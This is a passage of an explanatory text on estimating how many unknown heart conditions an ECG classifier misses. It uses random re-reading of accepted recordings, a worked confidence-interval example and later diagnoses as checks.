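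A watch that checks ECGs for atrial fibrillation raises a similar difficulty if it can answer "inconclusive". That answer could come from a loose contact, a known rhythm that is hard to read, or a rhythm outside the watch's categories, and the total number of inconclusive results doesn't separate these causes. The total may also miss recordings that mix known and unseen conditions, since a watch that correctly reports atrial fibrillation in a patient who also has bundle branch block has given a conclusive answer. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need a hospital ECG from the same person at about the same time, read for every abnormality.

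### Counting the cases that nobody rejected

Checking only the rejected recordings shows what share of them were rejected correctly, but not what share of unknown conditions the system caught. The missed conditions are in the accepted recordings, which usually nobody reviews again. A hospital can estimate how many were missed by having specialists read a random sample of the accepted recordings.

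Suppose a system processes 10,000 ECGs in a year and rejects 500, and cardiologists find an unknown condition in 100 of those, so one rejection in five was justified. They also read 500 of the 9,500 accepted ECGs, chosen at random, and find an unknown condition in five. At that 1 percent rate, the system would have missed about 95 cases over the year and caught roughly half. This estimate is imprecise because five cases in 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent, which means the system could have caught between 31 and 76 percent of the unknown conditions.

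The cardiologists would have to read each tracing without seeing the system's answer and list everything abnormal. If they only checked whether the system's report was correct, they would mark the report on the patient with atrial fibrillation and a scar as correct. With the full lists, the hospital could divide the missed cases into mixed and purely unknown ones. This division would mean little with five missed cases, so several hospitals would have to pool their data.

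A second reading still can't reveal a disease that has not yet been described, or one that leaves no visible sign in the recording. Later diagnoses can reveal some of these cases. A patient whose ECG raised no concern may have a scan a year later that shows an old heart attack, and a hospital that keeps its recordings can then check the earlier tracing's score. Laboratories can do the same with stored methylation data when pathologists define a new tumour type. They can find the earlier samples of that type and count how many the classifier rejected and how many it matched to a different class.
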